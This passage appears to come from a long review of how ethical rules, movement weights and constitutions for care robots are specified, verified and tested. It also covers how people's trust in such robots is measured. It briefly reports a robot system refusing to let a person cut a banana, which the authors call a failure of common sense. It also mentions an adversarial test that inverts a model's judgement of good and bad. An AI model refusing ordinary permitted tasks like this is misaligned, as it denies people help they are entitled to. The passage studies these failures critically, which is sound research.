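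They suggest shortening the ban to one minute. If the alarm sounds after the fall, the rules can then no longer clash, because the ban always ends before the call is due. But any ban shorter than two minutes would achieve this, so consistency alone does not explain why they chose one minute. A clash is still possible if the alarm comes first. If the user falls and refuses help 90 seconds after the alarm, and the robot has not yet called, the ban covers the 30 seconds it has left to do so. The robot can avoid this by calling as soon as the alarm sounds.

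Shortening the ban also weakens the user's refusal, which now prevents a call for one minute instead of four. After that, the rule neither requires nor forbids a call, so a developer could make the robot call the moment the ban ends. Stakeholders should decide how long a refusal lasts, because the decision involves a trade-off between autonomy and safety. One minute may not be enough for someone like Louis, who usually gets up by himself.

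Both rules use the same action, so a ban on calling about a fall also stops the robot from reporting a fire. The team could resolve the clash without weakening the refusal by giving the robot a separate action for each emergency. Van de Poel calls this respecification, which means finding another acceptable way to put the same values into practice.

Alternatively, the smoke alarm could take priority over the ban, as Calinescu and colleagues assume when they describe how to build the robot. The shorter ban would then be unnecessary. The robot would also no longer have to wait a minute before reporting a fire when the alarm sounds three minutes after the fall. A consistency check would miss this problem because the original rules are consistent as long as the robot can wait.

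### When the person cannot answer

The fall rule has a worse fault, which doesn't involve a fire. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the exception applies and the robot must not call for four minutes. Because the exception replaces the original duty, the robot may call after that but doesn't have to, so it could leave the person on the floor indefinitely and still follow the rule. Calinescu and colleagues conclude that the robot could never call for such a person, but the rule only forbids calling during the first four minutes.

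Any carer would know that an unconscious person has not refused help. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) identifies the general problem that behaviour which seems obviously reasonable to people is very difficult to write as requirements.

The revised rule bans a call only if the person does not assent and is responsive. This requires a new capability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reaction. The table shows what changes:

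| Person on the floor | Original rule | Revised rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees to a call | Call within 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |
| Clearly refuses | No call for 4 minutes | No call for 1 minute |
| Is unconscious | No call for 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |
| Groans but does not answer | No call for 4 minutes | No call for 1 minute, if the robot counts a groan as a response |

The revised rule can still treat the person who groans as if they had refused help, even though they may be badly hurt. This happens because the rule counts the absence of a "yes" as a "no". If the robot checked for a refusal instead, it would call an ambulance for both the unconscious person and the one who groans. It would also call one for someone whose "no" it failed to hear. Many people would consider an unwanted ambulance visit the smaller harm, but the team should ask the people who will live with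 the robot.

### What the checks can detect

Automated checks look for four main kinds of fault:

| Fault | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | In some situation, the robot cannot obey every rule | It must report a fire but must not make a call |
| Redundancy | A rule adds nothing to the others | One rule gives the robot 30 minutes to open the curtains, but other rules already make it do so within 20 |
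| Insufficiency | The rules allow something harmful | The robot postpones a meal reminder and never gives it |
| Over-restrictiveness | The rules prevent something the robot is supposed to do | The robot should stay with someone for 30 minutes after a fall, but must call support within 10 minutes and leave within 15 minutes of calling |

In *Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Requirements* (2025), Getir Yaman, Ribeiro, Cavalcanti and their colleagues translate the rules into a mathematical language for describing events over time. Software then checks the possible sequences of events for conflicts and redundancies between pairs of rules. This method can find the clash between the smoke and fall rules.

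Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, check the whole set of rules together. Their software turns questions about the rules into logic problems. The rules are insufficient if some sequence of events could obey all of them and still end in a particular harm. They are too restrictive if no sequence that obeys them can achieve one of the robot's purposes.

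Checking the whole set matters because a problem may depend on more than two rules. Suppose a care home has these three:

- When a resident misses lunch, the robot alerts a nurse within five minutes.
- When the robot alerts a nurse, it enters the resident's room within five minutes.
- When a resident misses lunch, the robot stays out of her room for ten minutes.

The robot can obey the first and second rules together, or the first and third. The second and third clash only if it happens to alert a nurse soon after a missed lunch. With all three in force, the robot must break a rule after every missed lunch, because it has to enter within ten minutes and stay out.

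Feng and colleagues tested their method on 233 rules for nine systems, including ALMI and a drone that detects tree disease. The paper's abstract reports 62 faults, but the genuine faults listed for each system add up to 68. Most of these (38) were insufficiencies, meaning that the rules allowed something harmful. The software also raised six false alarms. ALMI's 39 rules contained three conflicts and one insufficiency. People had already reviewed the rules by hand, so the method can find faults that a team has missed. But those reviewers also co-wrote the paper, so the study is weaker evidence of how well an outside team would do.

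The software can check only for the harms and purposes that people specify. If nobody lists a missed meal as a possible harm, the software will not report that the meal reminder may never come.

### Building the robot and verifying it

Developers can use the rules to train the robot and to restrict it while it is running. The training data might include falls where the person agrees to a call and falls where they refuse. A guardrail, software that monitors the robot's decisions, can then block any that would break a rule. De Sanctis and colleagues built such a system and tested it in simulation and on a real robot. It kept the robot within its rules with negligible delay, and the rules were easy to change.

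Corrected mistakes can return at this stage. The revised fall rule requires the person's assent to a call for help only if the person is responsive. Calinescu and colleagues leave out this condition when they describe the guardrail, which blocks the call unless the person assents or something more urgent, such as a smoke alarm, takes priority. If a programmer followed this description, the robot would again fail to call for help when the person is unconscious. The team should therefore test the guardrail against the cases that led to the revision.

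Verification means checking that the robot's design obeys the rules in every situation the model covers. Engineers model the robot in a diagram-based language with a precise mathematical meaning, and software searches the model for a sequence of events that breaks a rule. Engineers can see from any such sequence, called a counterexample, what has to change.

In one design for ALMI, the engineers had mistakenly let the robot finish its current task before responding to an emergency. The software found this counterexample:

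1. The robot announces a meal and starts fetching ingredients.
2. The user falls.
3. Three minutes pass before the robot stops fetching ingredients.
4. Two more minutes pass before it establishes that the user wants help and calls.

The call comes five minutes after the fall, a minute too late. The fault comes from an ordinary decision about the order of tasks, not from a rule that ingredients matter more than a fallen person, so reviewing the rules alone would not have revealed it.

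Calinescu and colleagues treat cancelling the project as a legitimate outcome. A team might have to stop because stakeholders cannot agree, a necessary capability costs too much, or the robot is no longer useful without the features that caused concern. For example, if no affordable sensor can tell whether a fallen person is conscious, the team cannot build the revised fall rule. It could drop fall detection and keep the cooking reminders, but if users wanted the robot mainly for emergencies, it should cancel the project. To make cancellation a realistic option, the team needs to decide, before the company has spent most of its budget, who can order it.

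### Recording the values behind a rule

A finished rule doesn't show why somebody wrote it. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) record values as goals alongside what the system has to do. Each goal has a source, a principle and a proxy. For example, a goal about consent to monitoring comes from medical ethics and data-protection law, serves autonomy and uses the patient's consent as its proxy. Software converts the goals and the tasks that achieve them into SLEEC rules, so the team can trace a conflict back to the values behind it.

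They tried this on a network of body sensors that watches for medical emergencies. When a patient being monitored outdoors limited their consent, one rule required the monitoring to continue and another required it to stop. Two requirements engineers discussed the conflict with the system's engineer, who said that switching off the sensors would undermine the system's main function. The group therefore agreed to make the data anonymous and change how the system transmits it, and removed the rule restricting outdoor tracking.

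The goals made it easy to see which values were in conflict, but no patient took part in the discussion. Someone who objected to being monitored might still object to anonymous monitoring, just as Mr A might still object to a bathroom camera that stores no images. The engineers' solution may be the best available, but patients should at least know before putting on the sensors that they cannot fully withdraw consent while wearing them.

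### Help from language models

Automated checks usually treat the names of events as labels without meaning. Suppose one rule requires a robot with a low battery to mute its notifications, and another requires it to send the user a warning. People can see the contradiction, but the software can detect it only if someone has specified that a muted robot cannot deliver a warning.

In *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024) asked a language model to suggest such links for the nine systems from the earlier study. It proposed 103, and most of the reviewers, who had expertise in fields such as law and ethics, judged 53 correct. Adding the correct links exposed six new conflicts and seven new redundancies. Nine of these 13 faults were in the rules for a single hospital system, and none were in the home-care robot's. Because about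 half of the suggestions were wrong, people had to check every one. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but only people who know the setting can confirm some of the links.

Feng and colleagues also found that a more thorough set of rules can contain more faults. A lawyer and a doctor followed a structured process to write 57 rules for a robot that helps people with dementia at home, and these contained more than 30 faults. A philosopher and a psychologist, working without that structure on a health app, wrote fewer rules, which had no conflicts but covered fewer of the system's capabilities. A lack of contradictions therefore doesn't show that a set of rules is good. When the pairs swapped systems and used the full method, including automated checks, they fixed every fault, but took at least twice as long as the pair who had followed only the structured process.

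Language models can also explain faults in the rules. A checker may report a conflict as a string of event names and time steps, which a lawyer or carer would struggle to interpret. In *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025) used a model to describe the conflict in ordinary language and suggest two repairs. Two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology each had 25 minutes to correct a set of four rules. Both groups corrected only two rules without the model but all four with it, one group in 12.5 minutes and the other in 25.

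Both groups used the model first and then worked without it on a different system, so practice cannot explain why they did better with the model, although tiredness might. The sample is very small, and some of the suggestions contained syntax errors. The study measured only whether the groups removed the faults, not whether the repairs were good. A repair could resolve the clash between the smoke and fall rules by deleting the user's right to refuse and still pass the check. The model's output should therefore include how each repair would affect people, and stakeholders should choose between the repairs.

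### What rules miss

A set of rules can be consistent and still fail in a situation nobody foresaw. The fall rule applies whenever someone is on the floor, which could include a plumber under the sink or a grandchild playing, but not a user who has a stroke in her armchair. Townsend and colleagues accept that no list of exceptions can be complete, and suggest stopping when further work no longer increases confidence in a rule. This test has the same weakness as stopping interviews at saturation, so before stopping, the team could show the rules to people who have not seen them and ask how the robot might follow them and still do harm.

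Some behaviour is hard to capture in rules. A rule can specify when a robot should call for help, but how closely it should pass someone is usually easier to set as a penalty in its motion software. Robots that run on language models may follow a written constitution of broad principles.

Proxies can also stop reflecting the values they represent. If a user agrees to every call because she is tired of being asked, her assent is weak evidence of her autonomy. "Highly distressed" is also a difficult proxy because distress comes in degrees. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) expresses SLEEC rules in fuzzy logic, which allows a statement to be partly true. The rules then don't have to treat someone as either completely calm or completely distressed, but somebody still has to decide how much distress is enough for the robot to open the curtains.

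Even a good proxy is useful only if the robot can measure it. Suppose 1,000 conscious people fall, 800 want help and 200 refuse it, and the robot mishears 5% of answers in each group. It will record 190 real refusals and 40 from people who want help, so about one in six recorded refusals (40 ÷ 230) will be wrong. The robot would still pass verification, because it follows the rule for the answer it recorded.

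Asking again after a "no" could reduce these 40 errors to two if each mistake were independent of the last. Often it won't be, because a person whose speech is slurred the first time will probably be just as hard to understand the second time. Repeating the question also puts pressure on the 200 people who meant their refusal. The team should test the recogniser with people who have speech difficulties, and with people lying on the floor some distance from the microphone, before relying on a rule that depends on it. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) gives SLEEC rules a precise logical form but still describes an ethical review of the entire system as essential.

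## Setting movement and learned behaviour

A rule can keep the lunch robot outside a resident's door until she answers, but a rule for the trip down the corridor is harder to write. If a rule forbids the robot from passing within 1.2 metres of anyone, the robot will get stuck behind a wheelchair in a narrow corridor. Under the rule, a pass at 1.19 metres would also be a violation and one at 1.21 metres would be fine, although nobody in the corridor could tell them apart.

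Choosing how fast a robot moves and when it speaks both involve trade-offs. A robot that approaches a resident quickly may startle her, while a slow one keeps her waiting. If the robot waits for a pause before telling her that lunch is ready, she can finish her story but her soup gets colder. The specification therefore needs to give each consideration a relative weight. Developers can set the weights by hand, let software learn them from people's behaviour, or leave the trade-off to a general AI model that steers the robot.

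### Putting a price on space

A motion planner is the software that chooses a robot's path. It typically compares many possible paths, gives each a cost and takes the cheapest. The total adds up several separate costs, such as travel time and closeness to people, each multiplied by a weight. Suppose the lunch robot's planner uses this formula:

cost = travel time in seconds + *w* × metres short of 1.2

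The robot has two ways past a resident who is standing in the corridor. One takes 10 seconds and passes her at 0.5 metres, which is 0.7 metres short. The other takes 13 seconds and passes at 1.2 metres. Their costs are:

- Short path: 10 + 0.7*w*
- Wide path: 13

The costs are equal when 0.7*w* = 3, so the robot switches from the short path to the wide one when *w* passes about 4.3. With a weight of 4 it takes the short path (12.8 against 13), and with a weight of 5 it takes the wide one (13 against 13.5). At a weight of 4.3, the robot will take up to 4.3 seconds longer to give someone an extra metre of space.

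Giving one person more space often delays someone else. Here, the resident in the corridor gets more room, and another person waits three seconds longer for lunch. An engineer who sets the weight at 4 because the robot's movement looked good in the laboratory has chosen between their interests, perhaps without noticing.

How the planner calculates the penalty also matters. If both paths pass two residents on a bench and the planner adds a penalty for each, the robot changes path at a weight of 2.1. If the planner counts only the nearest person, the robot still changes path at 4.3. The planner could also square the shortfall, so that moving from 0.6 to 0.5 metres away adds 13 times as much to the penalty as moving from 1.2 to 1.1. This probably better reflects how people feel about a robot very close to them.

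A weight alone can still allow contact. With *w* at 4.3, a path that touches the resident adds a penalty equal to only 5.2 seconds of travel (1.2 × 4.3), so the robot would choose that path over a six-second detour. The team should prohibit contact with a hard limit and use weights only for the remaining choices.

Testing a weight on two paths may not show how the robot will behave when other paths are available. If the corridor also allows an 11-second path at 0.8 metres, the robot takes that one at any weight between about 3.3 and 5. Residents who had approved the wide path would then find the robot keeping a distance they had never been shown.

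### The Delft navigation study

Landuyt followed these choices through a project at Heemskerk Innovative Technology, a small Dutch robotics company. The robot, a wheeled TIAGo with arms, was meant to work as a porter in hospital and care-home corridors. The thesis draws on interviews with 19 people, including caregivers and only four robotics engineers. Much of the material from caregivers came from interviews that a partner project ran in its own way while Landuyt observed.

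The two groups used the same words for different things. One engineer described attentiveness as a trigger: a sensor detects that a patient has left the bed and sends an alarm. A carer talked about a robot that moves along with the patient and creates a shared moment. Landuyt used a value hierarchy to turn three of the values into requirements for navigation:

| Value | Carers' meaning | Engineers' meaning | Requirement for the robot |
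|---|---|---|---|
| Attentiveness | Reading a patient's body language | Detecting people and obstacles | Give people more weight than objects |
| Responsiveness | The patient feels acknowledged | The system gives a signal, such as a light | Show by its movement where it is going |
| Justice | Older people are not excluded | Everyone gets the same solution | Allow different settings in different places |

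The first requirement is closer to the engineers' meaning than to the carers'. A robot that gives extra weight to people may leave more room for a patient and still not notice that she is in pain. This may be the best a navigation system can do, but the team should tell the carers what the requirement leaves out.

The second requirement deliberately made the robot less efficient. TIAGo's base can slide sideways, which is quick but gives people no clue where the robot will go next. Landuyt therefore restricted the software so that the robot had to turn before moving in a new direction.

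To meet the requirements, Landuyt adapted an existing planner called Social Momentum. It compares 250 possible paths over the next three seconds and favours those that keep the robot on the side where it has started to pass someone. In the code, Landuyt found a weight of −11 (a reward) for keeping to the same side and a weight of 2 for progress towards the goal. Changing either weight required editing the program.

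Landuyt concludes that the robot valued politeness 5.5 times as much as efficiency. The ratio of the weights doesn't support this, because the planner multiplies them by quantities in different units. In the lunch example, measuring distance in centimetres would change the weight from 4.3 to 0.043 without changing the robot's path. A team can find out how the robot trades politeness against efficiency only by comparing the paths it takes. But Landuyt is right that a decision affecting everyone in the corridor was made in a line of code that no carer would ever read.

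### The same movement in different places

Landuyt then showed 20 people pairs of videos comparing the adapted planner with Nav2, a standard planner that tends to hold its line and stop when someone blocks the way. According to the thesis, hospital staff preferred Nav2 because it was predictable, and often found the adapted planner erratic. People from care homes preferred the robot that moved aside, and saw stopping and waiting as a lack of reciprocity.

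The individual answers show a weaker contrast. The thesis's appendix lists 16 of the 20 participants, and this table counts those who chose the planner that moves aside:

| Situation | Care homes (7 people) | Hospitals (6) | Clinics and disability care (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy corridor | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Narrow passage | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Nurse rushing to an emergency | 6 | 5 | 3 |

Even among the care-home participants, most chose the standard planner in both ordinary situations. The gap between care homes and hospitals in the busy corridor (three of seven against one of six) could well be due to chance, which would produce one at least as large in the same direction about a third of the time. The four missing answers could widen or narrow it. The clearest pattern is that 14 of the 16 wanted the robot to move aside for a rushing nurse, wherever they worked, which suggests that the situation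 mattered more than the institution.

Only one person on the list receives care, a care-home resident. Of the seven care-home participants, only this resident chose the robot that moved aside in the narrow passage. One answer is weak evidence, but it is a good reason to ask more residents before basing the robot's behaviour on staff preferences.

The comparison had other problems. The standard planner used a map of the building, while the adapted one sometimes struggled with walls, so some people may have been objecting to poor navigation rather than to politeness. The adapted planner moved more smoothly but often came within 0.45 metres of people, and in the busy corridor it came closer than the standard planner did. It rewarded the robot for keeping to one side, which does not guarantee that it keeps its distance. The simulated people in the tests followed fixed paths and never reacted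 to the robot.

Landuyt recommends different robot settings for hospitals and care homes, but the thesis contradicts itself about the safety margin. A table of guidelines gives the robot a narrow margin in hospitals and a wide one in care homes, while a later summary reverses the two. A developer could follow either and claim to have implemented the findings. Showing both margins to the people who had asked for more room would easily catch this mistake.

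Another recommendation is a slider that lets care staff choose between urgency and comfort while the robot is running. This would make the trade-off explicit, but staff would be deciding how much weight the robot gives to residents' space, and on a busy day they would have a reason to reduce that weight. The home could agree a minimum weight with residents and let staff adjust the slider only above it.

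### Learning from demonstrations, comparisons and corrections

Few people could say how many seconds of delay they would accept for an extra metre of space, but their behaviour may show it. Someone driving a robot through a crowd by remote control will slow down, drift to one side and leave extra room for a child without calculating any distances. Software can use this behaviour to estimate the weights, or it can imitate the driver directly.

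Robots can learn a task from a demonstration by a person. In *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences*, Karnan (2024) trained a robot to patrol a rectangular hallway using a video that someone filmed while walking with a handheld camera. The robot succeeded even though its camera was much lower than the handheld one. But a version of the system failed partway round a dimly lit hallway with a different floor plan, so people may need to give new demonstrations when a robot moves to a new building.

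Karnan collected demonstrations of socially acceptable robot driving among people and combined imitation with a conventional planner. Study participants generally preferred the combination to either method alone. This is encouraging for care homes, because a developer could keep the conventional planner's obstacle avoidance and use learning only for social behaviour.

In learning from comparisons, people watch two paths and choose one. Suppose 100 residents compare the lunch robot's short and wide paths. When the wide path takes three seconds longer, 70 choose it. When it takes six seconds longer, only 40 do. The Bradley-Terry model converts these results to log odds of 0.85 and −0.41, and a straight line between them crosses zero at about five seconds. Residents would therefore be evenly split if 0.7 metres of extra space added five seconds to the trip, which gives a weight of about 7.1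 (5 ÷ 0.7). If an engineer had guessed a weight of 4, the robot would have passed too close for most residents.

A correction is a change someone makes while the robot is moving, for instance by pushing it aside or taking over the controls. Suppose the weight is 3 and the robot takes the short path, but a carer steers it onto the wide one. A simple learning rule might raise the weight by 1 for each extra metre of space the carer gave. The first correction raises the weight to 3.7 and the second to 4.4, after which the robot takes the wide path by itself.

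The software can attribute a correction only to things it measures. If the carer was steering around a wet patch on the floor, the robot will wrongly learn to keep further from people. Asking her why she took over, at least for the first few corrections, would prevent many such errors.

These methods can recover distances, speeds and timing that interviews miss. They can also reveal priorities that people do not mention, though this is harder to establish. Landuyt argues that the emergency videos exposed a contradiction, because people stressed patients' autonomy in interviews but then chose the planner that prioritised traffic flow. But someone can care about autonomy and still want a robot to get out of a nurse's way. A choice between two videos shows which of the two movements someone prefers, but an interview is still needed to learn why.

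### Whose feedback counts

Learning methods use feedback from whoever can give it. In another of Karnan's projects, an operator ranked surfaces, for example pavement above grass and grass above bushes, and the robot chose its route accordingly. A robot using this method covered a three-mile trail with only two manual interventions. A related method gave an unfamiliar surface, such as pebble paving, the same rank as the known surface that felt most similar when the robot travelled over it.

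The operator's ranking is sensible for the robot, but it keeps the robot on the pavement, where space is needed by pedestrians who had no say in the ranking. A wheelchair user might well prefer a delivery robot to drive on the grass, but the system cannot learn this unless someone asks her.

A learning system may also mistake a lack of corrections for approval, when nobody needed to correct the robot because pedestrians always stepped aside. Demonstrations can mislead it in the same way. If a driver gets through a crowd because people make way for the robot, the recording looks like good driving.

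Frequent users can also outweigh everyone else. If ten staff each correct the robot 20 times and ten residents each correct it twice, staff supply 200 of the 220 corrections, or 91%. The team could give each person equal weight, but that would not help residents who cannot reach the controls. The team would have to collect those residents' preferences separately, for example by showing them pairs of videos or staging two approaches and asking which they prefer.

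### Written constitutions for robots

Many newer robots decide what to do next using vision-language models, which take in pictures and text. Developers can give such a model a robot constitution, which is a list of instructions in ordinary language that they place at the start of the model's input. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had models write constitutions from pictures of everyday scenes.

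The process starts with an ordinary photograph of a home or office. One model suggests a change that would make the scene risky, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator edits the photograph. The first model then writes instructions a robot might receive there, and rules against following the bad ones. One picture led to a rule against pointing a running chainsaw at any living being. Software combines the rules, leaving out those that repeat or contradict others.

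The researchers also used a model to amend rules automatically. The model generates a situation in which a rule would give a bad result, changes the rule to deal with it, and repeats the process. For instance, Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law forbids a robot to injure a human, which could stop it from performing life-saving surgery. The amended law allows the robot to minimise harm.

To test the constitutions, Sermanet and colleagues compared the model's judgements of instructions with human judgements. They also ran an adversarial test, in which they told the model to swap good and bad but still obey its constitution. The table shows how often the model agreed with people:

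| Constitution | Characters | Normal | Adversarial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Two lines about a good person, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 32 rules inspired by science fiction, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 rules from pictures, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

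The paper's headline figure of 84.3% averages two tests, a normal one and one in which the model's own judgement was inverted. In the normal test, the longest constitution scored about four percentage points higher than no constitution, and two lines about a good person scored slightly higher still. Long constitutions helped mainly in the inverted test. Even there, the comparison with no constitution is unfair, because the researchers asked that version whether an instruction was undesirable rather than whether it broke a rule.

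Sermanet and colleagues say that people should review a constitution carefully before using it. But the highest-scoring one is nearly 300,000 characters long (about 50,000 words), and few residents or care staff would read it. The 32-rule version scored only two points lower on average and is short enough to discuss in a meeting. Amendments don't always improve scores. Five rounds of amendments raised one constitution's average from 68.7% to 80.6%, but ten rounds lowered the average for Asimov's laws from 75.1% to 67.7%.

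In live trials, the system refused to let someone cut a banana because it classified the fruit as fragile, and an egg because it classified the egg as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues consider the first refusal a failure of common sense, but say the second raises a moral question on which people disagree. They conclude that people should amend constitutions to suit local values.

A care home would have to amend these constitutions a good deal. One requires the robot to "respect the privacy and property of others", which does not settle whether it may enter a room after knocking. Another line requires it to obtain consent "before performing any actions". If the robot asked before every action, residents would soon say yes without thinking. Models generated the rules from pictures, and nobody asked the people in a particular home what they wanted.

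Google DeepMind's later work has concentrated on testing how models handle physical danger. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, an expanded set of tests. Leading models understood danger less well from images and video than from text, and had trouble keeping to the physical limits of a particular robot. Smaller, faster models typically did worse, which matters because a moving robot must often respond quickly.

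The latest successor, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out on 30 July 2026 with the Gemini Robotics 2 models. According to Google DeepMind (2026), it tests whether a model refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when unsure. The new models can also stop a robot if someone comes too close. Asking for help would be useful at a resident's door, but somebody still has to decide whom the robot asks. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots after deployment, points out that the benchmark does not establish what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

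### Norms that nobody states

People rarely spell out the norms behind a request. Someone who asks for a mug wants a clean one when serving coffee but probably a dirty one when washing up. In *Where Norms and References Collide*, Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026) tested language models on requests like these and found that even the strongest struggled to apply the norms consistently, especially when the norms were unstated or conflicted.

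People often disagreed in their answers. The researchers kept 51 scenes in which the object they had predicted got the most votes or tied for the most. Even so, the share of answers that picked only that object ranged from 31% to 65%, depending on the norm. The scenes covered seven norms and two conflicts between norms, and agreement between people was slightly above chance for four of these nine and below it for the other five. A model's "wrong" answer may therefore match the choice of a large minority of people. Before a team counts a missed norm as a robot's error, it should check that the people around the robot share that norm.

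### Telling a model which value comes first

A care home might give its robot a single instruction, such as to put privacy first, instead of a long constitution. *Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested whether this works. Its benchmark, RobotValues, has 8,707 household scenes, each with a picture, some background and several possible actions. In one scene, water has spilled in a hallway where a woman is crouching in tears. The robot could clean the floor for safety or try to comfort her.

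The researchers first asked ten vision-language models to choose the most appropriate action. They grouped the actions by the household norms from Li and colleagues' survey and calculated Bradley-Terry scores. The models tended to favour safety and accommodating what people were doing, and to rank privacy and data security low.

They then told each model which value to prioritise. When that value matched the model's usual choice, the model picked a suitable action 65% to 80% of the time. When the value conflicted with its usual choice, accuracy fell to between 13% and 25%, averaging about 20%, which is roughly what choosing at random would achieve. The instruction may still have had some effect, since a model that always repeated its usual choice would have scored zero.

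Part of the problem was that models did not always recognise which value an action served. But even when they did, they chose correctly in only 16% to 29% of the conflicting cases. So a developer can't assume a robot will put privacy first just because it can explain which action protects privacy.

Han and colleagues trained one small model on part of the benchmark, which raised its accuracy in conflicting cases from 18% to 78% on scenes it had not seen. Its score on a separate test about values in text rose only from 48% to 53.5%, so some of the gain on the benchmark may have come from learning how the benchmark labels actions. Most of the ten models were small, with two to eight billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training). The results are therefore weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026 and more relevant to robots that need a small model for speed.

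The main limitation is that no real household took part. Language models wrote the scenes, the possible actions and first-person reactions for the people in each scene. Another model prompt then extracted values from those reactions. Details such as age, country and occupation came from an international survey, but its respondents never saw the scenes. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the value labels and mostly agreed with the automated filter. Their check tested whether the labels fit the invented reactions, not whether real people would have reacted that way.

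The benchmark can therefore show that models favour actions labelled as safe over actions labelled as private, and that an instruction often fails to change this. But it contains no evidence of how much weight people want privacy to have, so it cannot show that the models give it too little. Many of the caregivers who discussed Mr A's bathroom camera would have agreed with the models, but Mr A might not have. A model writing his reaction could easily attribute the caregivers' opinion to him.

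A care home could build a small version of the test using its own residents' answers. It could stage 20 or 30 situations, such as the robot arriving while a resident is dressing or talking to a visitor, and ask residents which action they would want. The developer could then give the robot's model the same situations, with and without an instruction to put privacy first, and count how often its choices matched the residents'. For actions where a mistake would be serious, such as opening a bathroom door, the robot should have a fixed rule that the model cannot override.

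## Testing whether people trust the robot, and whether they should

Once a care home has settled its robot's rules and movements, it has to find out how residents respond to them. Researchers usually measure how much people trust the robot, but a high score is a good result only if the robot is trustworthy.

*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025) describes trust as "a willingness to be vulnerable" to someone or something one cannot monitor. A robot is trustworthy to the extent that it does what people depend on it to do. Acceptance is willingness to have the robot around. Trust is calibrated when it matches the robot's trustworthiness.

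Suppose the lunch robot must wait at each door for permission, and does so on 99 visits out of 100. Four residents respond differently:

| Resident | What she expects | What she does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | It always waits | Undresses with the door unlocked | Trust, but slightly too much |
| Beth | It often walks in | Locks the door and refuses its visits | A trustworthy robot without trust or acceptance |
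| Clara | It waits about 99 times in 100 | Asks for a carer because she enjoys the company | Calibrated trust without acceptance |
| Doris | It often walks in | Lets it come because nobody else will fetch her | Acceptance without trust |

If a software fault made the robot walk in one time in two, Beth and Doris would be roughly right about it. Their distrust would be calibrated, and the home should repair the robot rather than reassure them.

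*More than just a Tool* (Chi, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2024) found a similar gap between trust and acceptance. Twelve employees of a Honda research institute walked through a virtual city where robots delivered goods and also helped people, for instance by warning them about traffic. Eight expressed complete trust in the robots' capabilities, but only six were open to the robots having a social role, and some thought a delivery robot should focus on its delivery.

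### What the measures miss

Researchers measure trust mainly with questionnaires and behavioural tasks, as Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues (2021) point out in *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?*. One widely used questionnaire is the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, which Malle and Ullman (2023) describe in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT*. Its current version has 20 items in five groups of four. *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024) lists them under two broader headings:

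| Type of trust | Group | Sample items |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Reliable | Predictable, dependable |
| Performance | Competent | Skilled, capable |
| Moral | Ethical | Principled, has integrity |
| Moral | Transparent | Sincere, candid |
| Moral | Benevolent | Kind, considerate |

People's judgements of a robot should be measured separately because one can rise while another falls. *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025) compared a robot that handed people an ice cream normally with one that playfully tricked them first. People enjoyed the robot that tricked them more and rated it more competent, but they trusted it less and felt less safe. A care home that asked only about enjoyment and competence would have chosen that robot without learning that people trusted it less and felt less safe with it.

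Malle and Ullman call their scale a measure of perceived trustworthiness, so it records what people think of the robot rather than what they would risk by relying on it. They say it needs further validation. The expert checklist in HRI Scale Database's *Multdimensional Measure of Trust* (2024) notes that their paper reports no test of reliability or validity, and that much of the detail is in Ullman's dissertation. *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) points out that people helped develop the current version by sorting words online, so it may not work as well when people meet a robot in person.

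Researchers also disagree about whether to ask people if a robot is kind. The scale in *Mortal vs. Machine* covers only ability and value congruence, which is whether the robot weighs priorities as the person would. It leaves out benevolence because current robots cannot feel goodwill and many people skip questions about it. However, it is useful to know if a resident finds a robot considerate, even if her only reason is that it slows down for her.

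Reliance behaviour, meaning what people do with the robot's help or advice, can differ from the trust they report. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review, describes an experiment in which people said they trusted an agent more when it looked more human, but whether they used its advice depended mainly on how good the advice was.

Counting how often people follow a robot may not show whether they follow it at the right times. Suppose a robot gives two residents 100 reminders each to leave for therapy, and 80 of each resident's reminders are correct. Both residents follow 80 reminders. One follows all the correct ones and ignores the rest, perhaps because she checks the clock. Her reliance on the robot is well calibrated. The other resident's is not, because she follows 64 correct reminders and 16 wrong ones, which makes her just as likely to follow a wrong reminder as a correct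 one.

A team can measure willingness to continue by asking residents or by counting who keeps using the robot, but this willingness is closer to acceptance than to trust. Doris would score highly on it. To check calibration more directly, the team can ask each resident how many of the robot's next 20 visits will go as promised, then compare the answers with what happens.

### Whether shared values produce trust

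Much of the work on eliciting values is motivated by the hope that people will trust a robot that shares their values. Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman (2021), in *More Similar Values, More Trust?*, tested this with 89 people aged 22 to 32 and five text-based software agents, not physical robots. They used a questionnaire to rank ten values for each participant, then built one agent around the person's top two values, another around the next two, and so on.

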